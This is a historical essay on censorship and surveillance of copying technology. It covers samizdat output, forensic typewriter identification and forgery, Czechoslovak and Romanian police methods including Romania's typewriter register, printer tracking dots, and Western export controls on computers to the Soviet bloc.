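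Bertram counts more than 6,500 books and at least 5,500 periodicals that Poles had published outside censorship by 1989. The Soviet Union, with more than seven times as many people, had just over 300 periodicals. Czechoslovakia had about 80 periodicals and some 900 books. Hungary and East Germany had only a few dozen publications each. The Sejm Library (2019), which serves the Polish parliament, estimates that about 150 illegal titles appeared in Poland between 1976 and 1980, and the Hoover Institution in California held some 1,500 Polish serials by mid-1989.

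Machines explain only part of this gap. Poland had a tradition of secret publishing dating from the nineteenth century and the Second World War, and its police were milder than the Soviet police. In the 1970s its leaders held back from harsher repression for fear of losing Western loans. The security service recruited agents inside the movement, some of whom ran publishing houses, but it never controlled the whole movement. Soviet dissidents who obtained a duplicator might not have kept it for long.

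### How much it mattered

Bukovsky believed that millions of people read samizdat, though he admitted that nobody can establish the number. His claim is plausible for all texts combined over twenty years, since a short poem takes minutes to copy, but much less plausible for any one book. By the end of 1970, the KGB had identified about 300 people who produced political samizdat, mostly in a few large cities. Corti, who admired the movement, wrote that paper copies circulated almost entirely among educated people in such cities. Parisi (2015) describes the circle of authors and readers as perhaps not very large, but certainly active.

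The Soviet leadership took this small circle seriously. The Central Committee discussed samizdat three times in 1971 and asked officials to consider republishing some authors whose work had not appeared since the 1920s. According to the Open Society Archives' *Type-Writer*, ruling parties in several communist countries printed restricted bulletins for top officials on foreign broadcasts and underground literature. This attention is weak evidence that samizdat was influential, because security services tend to gain from reporting threats, but it does suggest that the leaders thought samizdat could do harm even with few readers.

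Poland is the best case for underground publishing having had a large political effect. In her history *Books Are Weapons* (2017), Siobhan Doucette argues that the Polish underground press built the networks, income and organisation that forced the government to negotiate in 1988. Readers financed the opposition by buying copies, and their number grew from thousands in the 1970s to millions in the 1980s. In the partly free election of June 1989, opposition candidates won 99 of the 100 Senate seats. The historian Stephen Kotkin puts more weight on unpayable foreign debt and on Mikhail Gorbachev's withdrawal of support.

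Communist rule also ended within months in Hungary and East Germany, where hardly anyone had printed underground books. A large underground press therefore cannot have been necessary for the collapse, which supports Kotkin on that point. Doucette's account better explains why Poland moved first and why its government had an organised opponent to negotiate with.

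## Tracing a page to the machine that made it

Soviet workplaces could lock up a few photocopiers, but typewriters were in every office and many homes. When the police found an anonymous typed page, they could try to identify the machine that had produced it. Document examiners had been doing this in fraud cases since the 1890s, and their method worked equally well on political leaflets.

### How examiners identify a typewriter

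An examiner begins with the features that all machines of one model share. In its standard, SWGDOC (2013), a working group of American document examiners, tells examiners to record the characters per inch, the line spacing, and the size and design of the letters. The longest line on the page also helps, because the machine must have been wide enough to type it. The examiner then searches a library of known designs for the typeface. This often leaves several possible models, since many manufacturers bought their type from the same suppliers, as Moryan points out in *Cause of Typewriter Printwheel Damage Observed in the Questioned Document*. Some typefaces differ in only a few characters, which a short leaflet may not contain.

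After identifying the model, the examiner looks for defects that distinguish one machine from another. On most older typewriters, each key swings a metal bar with a letter on its end against an inked ribbon. Bars bend and letters chip with use, so a letter may print too high or too far left, lean, or come out darker on one side. Capitals may sit above or below the line of the small letters if the shift mechanism is out of adjustment.

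Each of these defects is common, but a combination is rarer. Suppose one machine in 20 prints a high "e", one in 20 has a chipped "r" and one in 20 has a leaning "t". If the defects are independent, only one machine in 8,000 has all three (20 × 20 × 20). They may not be independent, because a whole batch can share a factory fault.

Finally, the examiner compares the page with a sample from a suspect machine. *Examination of a Typewritten Document* (Attenberger and Kanaskie, 1981) sets out the FBI's guidance to its investigators on taking one. They were to type the whole disputed text, including its errors, and every character on the keyboard. They were also to note the make, model and serial number, and send the laboratory the samples, not the typewriter. The guidance also had them check the ribbon for readable text. On some plastic ribbons each keystroke strikes a fresh spot, so the ribbon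 keeps a copy of everything typed with it.

A sample goes out of date as the machine wears or a mechanic repairs it. This may be one reason Romanian owners had to bring their typewriters to the police repeatedly.

In 1891 Arthur Conan Doyle had Sherlock Holmes say that a typewriter has as much individuality as a person's handwriting, unless it is quite new. Courts accepted typing evidence early. In the 1893 New Jersey case of Levy v. Rust, an expert used a magnifying glass to show the judge seven suspect papers, and the judge found the same peculiarities in all of them. By 1925 a New York court considered it settled law that typing samples were admissible for comparison, according to *A History of Forgery* (Bradford and Bradford, 1992).

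### Forgery by typewriter

If defects identify a machine, somebody who copies them can frame its owner. The first known attempt to copy them was made to clear a guilty man. A New York lawyer named Risley had used his Underwood to add the words "the same" to another lawyer's affidavit. An examiner found thirteen differences between the added words and the rest of the page, which had been typed on a Remington, and traced the words to Risley's machine. Before the trial, Risley asked a mechanic to alter a second Underwood to type the words the same way, so that he could argue they might have come from either machine. The examiner showed that the altered machine differed from Risley's, and the mechanic later testified that he had made fewer changes than he should have.

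British intelligence did better during the Second World War, when it wanted Brazil to close an Italian airline that carried German and Italian agents. At a camp in Canada, its forgers rebuilt an Olivetti to match the faults of a typewriter in the airline's head office, and typed a letter that called the Brazilian president, Getúlio Vargas, a "little fat man". Vargas cancelled the airline's landing rights. Bradford and Bradford credit the letter with helping to turn Brazil against the Axis, but they probably overstate its effect, since the United States entered the war at about the same time. The letter also faced an easier test, since it only had to anger Vargas, while Risley's machine had to get past an expert witness who was looking for differences.

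The best-known dispute concerns Alger Hiss, a former American diplomat. In 1948 Whittaker Chambers, who had worked for Soviet intelligence, accused Hiss of passing him government papers. Chambers produced typed copies, and an FBI examiner testified that the typing matched letters from the Hiss household. A jury convicted Hiss of perjury in January 1950. oztypewriter's *EXHIBIT A* (2016) quotes Hiss as saying, just before his sentencing, that he was confident the world would one day learn how Chambers had carried out "forgery by typewriter". His lawyers later had an engineer build a machine to imitate the typing, but the judge refused a new trial.

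A good imitation would have shown that forgery was possible, but not that Chambers did it. Based on other evidence, many historians now think Hiss was guilty, though he still has defenders. Suspicion of forgery also spread beyond his case. In 1984 Gil Green, a leading American communist, wrote in The Nation that he had found evidence of typewriter forgery by the FBI in 20,000 pages of documents.

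Building a typewriter that imitates another takes a skilled mechanic, a sample of the original's typing and a lot of time, while borrowing the original for an hour takes none of these. A police force that keeps samples of everyone's typing and can enter their homes could do either, so a typewriter register also makes it easier for the police to fabricate evidence.

### Searching a million typewriters

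Suppose a country has one million typewriters and the police compare a leaflet with a typing sample from every one. Suppose also that they always recognise the right machine, but that one in every 10,000 of the others matches by chance. The search then produces the right machine and about 100 others (1,000,000 ÷ 10,000). Based on the typing alone, the owner of each matching machine has about a 1 in 101 chance of owning the one that typed the leaflet.

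If the police found the defendant by searching the register, the chance that the defendant's machine typed the leaflet is about 1 per cent. A court could easily get this wrong. A prosecutor could truthfully say that only one typewriter in 10,000 would match the leaflet, and a judge might conclude from that figure that the defendant is almost certainly guilty.

The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption. The true rate would be far lower for a long letter from a battered machine and far higher for a few lines from a new one. The search would also be slow, since one clerk working full-time at a minute per sample would need about eight years to check a million samples. Sorting the samples by typeface beforehand would cut this to about five months if one machine in 20 had the right typeface.

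Now suppose owners never registered a fifth of the machines. The police then have 800,000 samples, and a search produces about 80 innocent matches. If the leaflet's author is as likely as anyone else to have an unregistered typewriter, one search in five produces only innocent people. The police could not tell when this had happened, because the list would have about 80 names either way. In practice, people who write leaflets would be more likely than others to hide a machine, as Carmen Bugan's parents did in Romania. If half of all leaflets came from hidden typewriters, half of the searches would fail, even though the register covered 80 per cent of machines.

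Typing evidence is much stronger when the police already have a short list of suspects. Among 50 innocent people there would be 0.005 chance matches on average. If the police thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the author was one of their 50 suspects, a single match would make them about 99 per cent sure they had found the author. But they have to get the list from another source, such as informers.

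### The Czechoslovak files

Czechoslovakia's political police, State Security, had to add every suspicious typed leaflet or letter they found to a central file that distinguished typewriters by their defects. Petr Placák describes the system in *Securitas Imperii č. 1*, a collection from the Czech office that investigates communist crimes (Úřad dokumentace a vyšetřování zločinů komunismu). A match connected a new page to an older one, so it gave the police a name only if they already knew who had typed the older page. The file must have been much smaller than a register of all typewriters, so it would have produced fewer chance matches, but it was no help if someone used a machine that had never typed anything suspicious.

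In 1987 people connected with Charter 77, a human rights movement, wrote to members of parliament proposing laws against political and religious discrimination. Parliament gave the letters to State Security, whose experts found that they came from ten typewriters. One was on file because someone had used it to type a samizdat journal, and the police were already watching its owner. State Security sent the letters for fingerprint, biological and handwriting tests, used its informers and secretly searched the organisers' flats. Its own investigators advised that the letters were not a crime, because the constitution let citizens petition parliament. State Security then planned to discredit the campaign by filming signatories who were mentally ill or dependent on alcohol and showing them on television.

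Experts also examined an abusive anonymous letter to Vasil Biľak, a senior party official. The typewriter was not on file. It was a Consul made between 1983 and 1985, which was little help without a list of buyers. The paper and envelope were of kinds sold everywhere. The writer had not licked the envelope, so there was no saliva to test for blood group or sex. Psychologists offered a description that would have fitted many people, suggesting an educated city dweller aged about 35 to 45 who was perhaps not quite sane, given the amount of swearing.

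Between January 1969 and August 1971, a police warrant officer wrote over 70 anonymous letters from the town of Přerov to politicians, courts and newspapers, usually in the name of a resistance movement he had invented. State Security opened a case in March 1969 and suspended it in May for lack of evidence. Later tests showed the writer's blood group and that he was using a prewar German typewriter. State Security did not identify him until September 1971, and a court sentenced him to four years.

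It is unclear how State Security found him. Vilímek's study of anonymous protest, *To koukáte, bolševici, kdo vám šlape po Měsíci!* (2017), found that many case files do not explain how the police identified the writer. Chance often played a part. Some writers sent a letter to a colleague or neighbour, who recognised a phrase. Others complained about the government aloud, and somebody reported them. The police then searched the flat and found the typewriter. In cases like these, the typing probably confirmed an existing suspicion.

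In Lucie Váchová's case, the police had a suspect but never found the typewriters. A man saw her putting a leaflet for an August demonstration into a letterbox and reported her. In her flat the police found used stencils with the text of the leaflet, but the typewriters that had cut them had not typed any samizdat before and so were not on file. The police had 146 of the 8,000 leaflets, and they fingerprinted some of the people who had handed one in. In October 1989 the court ruled that nobody had proved she made or distributed the leaflets, only that she had let others make them in her flat, and fined her. Placák had founded the group that issued the leaflets, so he was not neutral, but he accepts that the judge may also have sensed that the government was about to fall.

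State Security's statistics suggest more success than these cases do. It reported solving 16.6 per cent of cases involving illegal writings in 1981 and 42.5 per cent in 1986, but it identified almost the same number of people in both years, 257 and 265. Placák thinks that local offices were leaving unsolved cases out of their reports. State Security estimated that it saw only 20 to 60 per cent of such writings.

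Writers adapted too. After the party tightened control of duplicating machines in 1970, the police found more handwritten texts and more made with children's printing sets. Some writers posted their letters while travelling for work or on holiday. Handwriting could also identify a writer. In one case in the Security Services Archive's *How to Identify an Anonymous Writer*, the suspect was a former State Security officer, and the police got a sample of his handwriting from an informer's file he had once kept. Another writer cut single letters out of a magazine, so the police tested the page for fingerprints and blood group instead.

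### Yellow dots from the factory

Many colour laser printers make pages traceable, as typewriter registers did, by printing a pattern of yellow dots, each less than a millimetre across, on every page. In November 2004 the magazine PC World reported that several manufacturers were encoding serial numbers this way and that governments were using the marks to track counterfeiters. The US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeit money, admitted making a deal with some of the manufacturers, according to *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group.

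In 2005 EFF worked out the code for the Xerox DocuColor line of printers. Supporters sent in sample pages, and the researchers also printed the same page repeatedly on one machine. Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots* describes how one part of the pattern stayed the same each time while another changed in small steps. The constant part held the printer's serial number, and the changing part held the date and time.

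The pattern is a grid of 15 columns by 8 rows. A dot stands for 1 and a gap for 0, so each column encodes a number in binary. Each row and column also has a check dot, which helps a reader spot a dot that failed to print. If one row and one column hold the checks, 14 columns of seven positions remain for data. Seven binary digits can represent any number up to 127, enough for an hour, a minute or two digits of a serial number.

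Other codes were harder to read. EFF's *Decoding Identifying Printer Information* (2007), a set of talk slides, reports that the researchers had partly decoded the date and time on Epson and Konica Minolta printers but not the serial number. Canon's pattern repeated but looked chaotic. EFF encouraged people to buy printers without yellow dots, but could not promise that those printers had no other hidden code.

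A serial number avoids chance matches, because no two printers from one manufacturer should share one. The police do not need to collect samples or wait for the machine to wear, but they cannot find the owner from the number alone if the buyer paid cash or resold the printer. The system also depends on a few manufacturers cooperating, and it was probably most useful while it was secret. Now that the DocuColor code is public, a careful person can use a black-and-white printer, and a skilled one could presumably print somebody else's code.

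Police forces have published little about how often they use the dots. The best-known case since then is Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, who printed a secret report on Russian hacking in May 2017 and mailed it to The Intercept, a news website. When The Intercept published scans of the pages, outside researchers found the dots and read the printer's serial number and the date of printing. But the FBI's sworn account of how it found Winner cited ordinary computer records. An audit showed that six people had printed the report, and only Winner had had email contact with The Intercept from her work computer.

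## Romania's typewriter register, 1950–1989

Romania's government first ordered owners to register their typewriters in 1950, and in 1983 it issued a stricter decree that let the police refuse a person permission to have one. It wanted every typewriter on file in advance, whereas the Czechoslovak police put one on file only after somebody had typed something suspicious on it.

### The decree of July 1950

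The communists who took over Romania after the Second World War regulated printing first. A decree of 20 May 1949 set up a press office that had to approve every newspaper, magazine, poster and book, along with the sale and import of printed matter. The text is in *Recht in Fesseln* ("Law in Chains", 1955), a German-language collection of documents from the International Commission of Jurists. Printing shops were few and easy to find, so they could hardly avoid the press office, but someone typing at home could ignore it.

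The typewriter decree followed on 9 July 1950. It apparently gave owners of typewriters and duplicating machines until some time that month to register them with the Militia, communist Romania's ordinary police. The CIA heard that officials wanted to keep such machines away from people the government did not trust, according to its one-page intelligence report *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950 Requiring Owners of Typewriters* (1950). Officials reportedly hoped this would stop leaflets attacking the government, calls for sabotage, and insulting letters to party and state officials.

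The CIA marked the report as unevaluated, so its informant may have been guessing at the motive. But the government had good reason to be nervous. That same month, members of an armed resistance group in the Vrancea region occupied the post office, council building and Militia station at Bârsești, according to *Securitatea si Secretul Corespondentei* ("The Securitate and the Secrecy of Correspondence"), an article from Poșta Română (the Romanian post office) that draws on secret police files. The authorities quickly crushed the uprising and in 1952 executed the local postmaster for his part in it.

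The informant expected the police to confiscate typewriters once owners had registered them. Registration makes confiscation easy because owners tell the police where the machines are. But owners who expect to lose their typewriters have a reason not to register them, especially if they type leaflets. The government does not seem to have published how many machines it registered or seized.

### What the 1983 decree required

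By the early 1980s Ceaușescu was regulating much of daily life by decree. Pavel Câmpeanu, a sociologist who had once shared a prison cell with him, smuggled out a description, *Birth and Death in Romania*, which The New York Review of Books printed without his name (Câmpeanu 1986). It reported that buying more than a month's supply of sugar or flour could bring up to five years in prison. A worker who brought matches onto the factory floor risked up to two years. The fine for cooking on an electric hotplate was 5,000 lei, about two months' average pay.

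The new typewriter decree took effect on 28 April 1983. Its stated purpose was to stop people typing anti-communist leaflets, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*, an essay from that spring. It covered copiers as well. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Situation Report* (1983) on Romania, dated ten days earlier, has an item headed "New Restrictions on the Use of Typewriters and Copying Machines". Put together, the accounts from the time and later give these rules:

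- Registration: private owners had to take their typewriters to the police, who recorded each machine and took a sample of its typing.
- Permission: the police issued permits, and they could refuse anyone they considered a danger to "public order or state security".
- Confiscation: a person who did not get a permit lost the typewriter without compensation.
- Lending and use: owners could not rent their machines out or use them away from home.
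- Supply: shops did not sell typewriters to the public, and owners had to explain why they needed one.
- Inspection: owners had to bring the machine back regularly so that the police could check it.

Registration alone lets the police know where a machine is. The permit requirement made the decree a form of licensing, since no one could now own a typewriter without the state's approval. The ground for refusing a permit was vague enough to cover anyone the police distrusted, even if they had broken no law.

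The details about permits and confiscation come from The Eighth Hungarian Tribe (1983), a magazine that campaigned in the United States for the Hungarian minority in Romania. It took the wording about public order from an American newspaper of 15 April. It also named the decree's first known victim, Ilona Bartha, an 84-year-old widow in Cluj. Her late husband, a journalist, had left a heavy old typewriter in the attic of a house she now shared with five other families. According to the magazine, she reported it to the police and told them they could take it for good, because she could not carry it. A week later they took it and arrested her, and she got three months in jail for owning an unregistered machine.

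Nobody seems to have confirmed this story, and the magazine had reason to choose the worst one it could find. It also presented the decree, which applied to the whole country, as an attack on Hungarians. If the story is true, the decree's first victim was a woman who had volunteered the information the police used against her.

### Registration day

The writer who described the snowbound procession of typewriters for PEN America remembered learning in 1983 that the two most dangerous objects at home were an air-gun and a typewriter. The government banned guns, and the police collected the air-gun but let the family keep the typewriter if they registered it. Romania could do without privately owned air-guns, but journalists, translators and many others needed typewriters for work the state wanted done.

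Each session took place in one hall on one afternoon. Câmpeanu confirms the winter ban on private cars and adds that in the winter of 1984–85 the authorities virtually cut off the heating in every city while the temperature fell to minus 20.

Accounts differ on whether typewriter owners reported to the police once or three times a year. Once is more likely to have been the general rule, because Câmpeanu reported this while the register was in use, and the Associated Press gives the same figure in a later account of communist Romania. Some local police may have called owners in more often.

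The police checked a typewriter's keys as well as its typing because filing down a letter or swapping a type bar would have made the earlier sample of its type useless.

The register probably required little police work. Romania had about 22.7 million people in 1985. If one in a hundred owned a typewriter and the police spent ten minutes a year on each of the 227,000 machines, the work would have taken about 38,000 hours, or 19 full-time clerks. If each owner spent three hours a year carrying the machine, waiting, typing and going home, the owners together would have spent about 680,000 hours, or 18 times as much. Three sessions a year would triple both figures. The number of typewriters and the times are guesses, but the ratio does not depend on the number of typewriters.

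These hours were in addition to a 46-hour working week. According to Câmpeanu, people in cities often spent another three or four hours a day shopping for food.

### Ion Bugan's hidden typewriter

The best-known Romanian who evaded the register is Ion Bugan, whose daughter Carmen wrote *Burying the Typewriter*. He and his wife, Mioara, typed leaflets calling for democracy on a typewriter they kept buried in the garden, and showed the police a different one. Carmen Bugan told the Guardian that, according to his files, the Securitate, Romania's secret police, had been watching him since 1961, when he praised America's race to the moon.

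On 10 March 1983, while Mioara was in hospital after giving birth, Bugan drove to Bucharest, stopped his Dacia in a rush-hour street and fixed two banners to the roof. On one he called Ceaușescu a criminal and said the people did not want him as leader. On the other he asked the army, the judges and the police whether they were defending the Ceaușescu dynasty or human rights. The police arrested him. Amnesty International's *Romania Human Rights Violations in the Eighties* (1987) almost certainly refers to Bugan when it describes an unnamed 50-year-old electrician who got ten years in prison for driving through central Bucharest with a picture of Ceaușescu and the words "We don't want you, hangman".

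The 1983 decree took effect seven weeks after the arrest, so it played no part in it. But the police must already have been inspecting typewriters, or the Bugans would not have needed one to show them. The 1950 register had probably survived in some form, which would also explain why Radio Free Europe called the 1983 rules "new restrictions".

The older register did not lead the police to him either. The Securitate dug up the typewriter when they searched the house after his arrest. The register had failed to stop a man the secret police had watched for more than twenty years from keeping a secret typewriter. It may have made him more careful, since he kept a second machine and buried it before daylight, which would have limited how much he could type. His daughter's interviews do not mention the police tracing a leaflet to the house, and he was caught because he protested openly, using his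 own number plates.

The files do include a sample of typing from the hidden machine, a short story that Carmen Bugan wrote on it when she was 11. The police probably found it in the search, when it was no longer useful to them. If they had found it earlier, they could have compared it with leaflets and perhaps traced the family that way, a risk the parents may not have noticed.

The Securitate put far more work into monitoring the family than a typewriter inspection required. It hid microphones in their home and forced neighbours and friends to inform on them. Carmen Bugan said on The World, an American radio programme, that the files on the family ran to more than 4,500 pages and recorded their meals, their quarrels and the dreams they told each other in the morning. The authorities banned her mother from teaching and forced her to divorce. Ion Bugan was released from prison in an amnesty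 in 1987. The family left Romania in November 1989, a month before the revolution.

### How the Securitate caught other writers

Most Romanians whose cases are known were caught by means other than their typewriters. Amnesty International, which campaigned for their release, lists a 56-year-old building worker who got nine years for giving a speech and handing out leaflets against Ceaușescu. A teacher got eight years for complaining to a foreign radio station that his school had unfairly dismissed him, and he died in prison. In neither case did the police need to find out who the author was. They reportedly tortured a 28-year-old Baptist to learn where the religious literature in his home had come from.

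Anonymous writers were harder to find, and the Securitate relied heavily on intercepted mail to trace them. A special section, known from 1973 as Unit S, opened letters and tried to identify who had written petitions and leaflets. According to Poșta Română, it had seven departments, including one for intercepting mail and examining handwriting and other documents, and a laboratory. Its staff checked for false return addresses and for several envelopes posted at the same time, and noted how people placed their stamps. In April 1985 they were instructed to hold back mail with ideas hostile to the state. The unit passed suspicious letters to other Securitate offices. If it heard nothing within 24 hours, it put the letter back in the post, because a long delay might have made people suspect that their mail was being read. Officers sometimes revealed the surveillance by leaving their notes in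 the envelope.

Unit S could match typed letters against the register, and it may well have done so, but documented cases in which the register itself led the police to an author are hard to find. This suggests that the police identified most authors through informers, microphones and opened mail. The evidence is weak, however, because Czechoslovak files often omit how the police identified a writer, and Romanian files may be no better. The police also combined these methods, checking the letters of anyone already under suspicion, such as Artaxerxe Bubulac, a Bucharest engineer who had asked unsuccessfully to emigrate in 1968. He hid appeals to the United Nations in envelopes addressed to American and British companies, with a note asking them to forward the contents. By the end of 1970 he was facing prosecution.

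Informers worried Romanian dissidents most. Ernő Borbély, a philosophy teacher who founded a secret Union of Hungarians in Transylvania, told Radio Romania International in 2002 that the Securitate was tapping the group everywhere and had collaborators all over the country. He therefore kept the group's core to three people. The police discovered them anyway, before they could gather the 50 or 100 members Borbély thought would be too many for the state to kill.

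Other people avoided machines altogether, so the typewriter register could not stop them. In 1981 a teenager, Mugur Călinescu, heard Radio Free Europe and began writing slogans against the government on walls and fences in the northern town of Botoșani. He continued for a few months before the Securitate caught him, according to *Mugur Călinescu (1965-1985)*, an article in a Romanian journal on the history of totalitarianism.

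Valentin Hurduc, a printer at the party newspaper, Scânteia, smuggled out parts and materials and built a press at home. In 1988 and 1989 he scattered about 20,000 leaflets over central Bucharest, using small home-made charges of water and carbide packed into pipes, cans and bottles. According to the Romanian Cultural Institute's *The History of Romania in One Object* (2020), the Securitate quickly found most other leaflet writers but never caught Hurduc. The figure of 20,000 probably comes from Hurduc himself.

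Typing 20,000 one-page leaflets five copies at a time would have taken 4,000 typings, or 400 hours at ten pages an hour. Hurduc's press saved him nearly all of that time, and its letters would not have matched any typewriter on the register. He got around both decrees by stealing from the one kind of workplace that had to have printing equipment, which the state needed to produce its own newspaper.

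### What the register can take credit for

Romania's underground press was weak, but it is unclear how much of this was due to the register, because the country also had the harshest political police in the region. The register probably had some effect of its own, though a hypothetical example shows how small it could have been.

Suppose Romanians would have typed 1,000 leaflets in a year with no controls, that fear of the police cut this to 50, and that the register stopped a fifth of those, leaving 40. The police and the register together would have prevented 96 per cent of the leaflets, but the register would have accounted for only one percentage point. In a country with milder police, where people still typed 600 leaflets, a register that also stopped a fifth would have prevented 120. It would probably have stopped a smaller share, though, because a freer country would have had fewer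 police to enforce it and owners would have had less reason to fear them.

The timing also suggests that the register did little to keep Romanian dissent weak, because dissent was already weak well before the stricter decree of 1983. In early 1977 the novelist Paul Goma wrote an open letter about human rights to the governments that had signed the Helsinki agreement of 1975, and more than 200 people added their signatures. The police arrested him in April, interrogated many of the others, and sent some to psychiatric hospitals or forced labour. Goma left the country that November. In the winter of 1977–78, copies of a protest by Károly Király, an ethnic Hungarian party official, circulated in Transylvania, and the police searched homes for them. In both cases the police pursued people who had signed their names. By the late 1980s, although the stricter decree was in force, more leaflets were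 appearing in Bucharest because living conditions had become so much worse.

The comparison is flawed because some form of typewriter register probably existed in 1977 as well. No period of communist rule after 1950 can serve as a clean test of Romania without one.

Foreign radio also made typewriters less important. Amnesty International noted that, because of strict censorship, most Romanians could hear about human rights movements only by word of mouth or from foreign stations. Borbély's group wanted to get its texts to Radio Free Europe, Deutsche Welle and Voice of America, which would broadcast them back into the country. This required only one good copy, typed on a borrowed machine or written by hand. Opening the mail was therefore much more effective against such a plan than controlling the number of typewriters, which did little to stop it.

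The register was more useful to the police in other ways. It let them refuse a typewriter to anyone they already suspected, which may have stopped people who did not want to risk a second, hidden machine. It also made it easier to charge people. Proving that somebody made a leaflet is difficult, as the Czechoslovak police found with Lucie Váchová, but to prove that somebody had an unregistered typewriter, the police only had to find it. The World's description of such machines as contraband fits this, as does the alleged sentence of the widow in Cluj.

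The rule may also have kept owners with nothing to hide from typing anything risky. A clerk who had typed a set text in a police hall knew that the police had a sample of her machine's type on file, and the fear of being identified could deter her even though they rarely looked at it. Maintaining that fear cost the state almost nothing, which is the best argument that the register was worthwhile for Ceaușescu's government.

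The register mainly burdened people who obeyed it. The Bugans presented one typewriter to the police and kept typing on another, and Hurduc had no typewriter that the police needed to inspect. Thousands of owners who typed only harmless documents, such as letters and invoices, carried their machines through the snow for inspection.

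## Export controls on computers, 1949–2000s

Western governments tried to keep computers from communist countries through export controls, which are rules that require permission to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. Officials feared that computers would help Soviet engineers design missiles and nuclear weapons, although the same models were also used for payrolls and weather forecasts. Western governments could enforce the controls at their own borders, without searching Soviet offices. But the controls could only work if every country that made good computers refused the same sales.

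### How CoCom worked

Members of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, reached an understanding in November 1949 and began meeting in Paris the following January. CoCom had seven members at first and fifteen by 1953, including Japan. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) doubted that the members had ever put the arrangement in writing. The United States could push its allies to join because they needed its aid. In 1949 its aid to Western Europe came to $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe, but by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

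CoCom had one list for weapons, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods with possible military uses, such as jet engines and computers. In its early years it also restricted typewriters, according to ChinaTalk. The industrial list had three parts. Members agreed not to sell some goods without special permission, to sell others only in limited quantities, and to sell the rest only if they monitored how the buyer used them. OTA cites an estimate that the embargo covered 285 items in January 1952, during the Korean War, and 149 in 1976.

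A company that wanted to sell an embargoed computer applied to its own government, which asked CoCom for an exception. Delegates considered these requests every week, and any member could block a sale because decisions had to be unanimous. CoCom refused only 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States had objected in 30 of the 31 cases refused in 1977. Yet American companies made about half of all requests, largely because they led the world in computers, which accounted for 63 per cent of the value of approved exceptions that year.

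The controls were stronger than the low refusal rate suggests. Companies had little reason to apply when they expected a refusal, and the deals that CoCom refused tended to be larger. In 1976 it refused 4 per cent of the requests it decided, but 13 per cent by value. Applicants withdrew requests worth another $187 million, more than the $162 million that CoCom approved.

A government could also defy a CoCom refusal by declaring a "national interest exception", but this happened only about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments kept awkward cases away from the committee. The CIA thought CoCom's greatest weakness might be its dependence on exporters to report their own sales. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, members agreed to stop granting the Soviet Union exceptions for embargoed goods, according to the National Academies.

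### American rules on resale

The United States also controlled American goods after they had left the country. A French company that wanted to resell an American computer needed a new licence from the US Commerce Department, just as an American exporter would. ChinaTalk reports that no other member had such a rule.

European officials and businesses objected to the delays, and some suspected that Washington was holding up their sales to help American competitors. The historians Krige and Daniels quote a 1984 memo in which the British computer maker ICL complained of growing "technological imperialism".

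American firms lost business too. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let Sperry-Univac sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He changed his mind the following April, but a French firm eventually won the contract, so the refusal cost Sperry-Univac the sale without keeping a computer from Tass.

### Copying IBM

The Soviet Union and its allies based Ryad, their main family of large computers, on IBM's System/360 and later its System/370. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) describes this as a low-risk choice. IBM's design was known to work, and a compatible machine could run IBM's programs, which saved most of the cost of writing new ones.

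The CIA estimated that engineers needed one to four years to work out how to reproduce a microprocessor, but that a novice with one copy of a program could make more immediately. The ease of copying software later weakened American controls on encryption programs too.

A country that copies computers must wait for the original to be built, obtain one, work out how it is made and adapt the design to its own factories. The first Ryad machines arrived seven to eight years after the IBM models they copied. The CIA added about four years to the lag when it accounted for quantity, quality and price.

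The Soviet SM-4 was a copy of the PDP-11, a minicomputer made by the American company Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), and ran DEC's software unchanged. Soviet managers hoped to make 1,000 machines a year in the SM series by 1982. By the end of 1981, DEC had almost 100,000 PDP-11s in use around the world.

### Smuggling computers

Soviet buyers also got machines illegally. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes two buying programmes. In one, a military commission collected weapons designers' requests for single machines and documents, and set aside about half a billion roubles a year to fill them. The other used the trade ministry and private dealers to buy production equipment in bulk. American officials had identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that diverted goods.

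The best-known dealer was Richard Mueller, a West German who at one point had more than 75 companies. In 1981 the United States put him on a list of forbidden customers, but this could block a sale only if the seller knew he was behind the buyer. Time reported that he still bought two new VAX 11-780 minicomputers from DEC's West German subsidiary through a firm he controlled.

In 1983 Mueller tried to send seven large VAX computers, which front companies had bought in the United States, to the Soviet Union through South Africa. *Computer probe* (The Press, 1983) reported that Swedish police and customs officers were watching four crates in the port of Helsingborg that November. Sweden and West Germany seized much of the shipment. The US Defense Department later traded these VAXes to the Air Force for an unwanted IBM computer, which it used to track export licences. Tech Monitor reported that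 a notice in the new computer centre dedicated it to the KGB, "which funded this project".

The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet computer device siezed on return to US* reports that federal agents in California seized a $70,000 image processor after the Soviets sent it back to its maker for an upgrade. The device, which was suitable for analysing satellite photographs, had reached the Soviet Union illegally through Britain.

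Smugglers kept trying after these seizures. In December 1988 American customs officers arrested a man in Miami for allegedly trying to ship a $1.1 million VAX 8800 to Bulgaria, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

Soviet buyers still obtained more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, by the Office of the Secretary of Defense's count, although some were legal purchases. The office also estimated that trading companies might be supplying the Soviet bloc with as many as 100 million chips a year.

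The Soviet economy made poor use of much of the technology it bought. ChinaTalk reports that ministries and enterprises bid against each other for the same IBM computers, with a truck factory competing against the state tourism agency and the Olympic committee. In December 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a complete computer-memory factory in Yerevan with a capacity of 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months the factory made fewer than eight million bits, about 4 per cent of capacity for that period. The CIA attributed the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals, not to the Japanese equipment.

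### Did the controls widen the Soviet lag?

The CIA estimated the American lead in 1985 by comparing the dates when each country first delivered similar civilian products.

| Technology | American lead |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Large mainframes | 7–8 years |
| High-performance disk drives | about 10 years |

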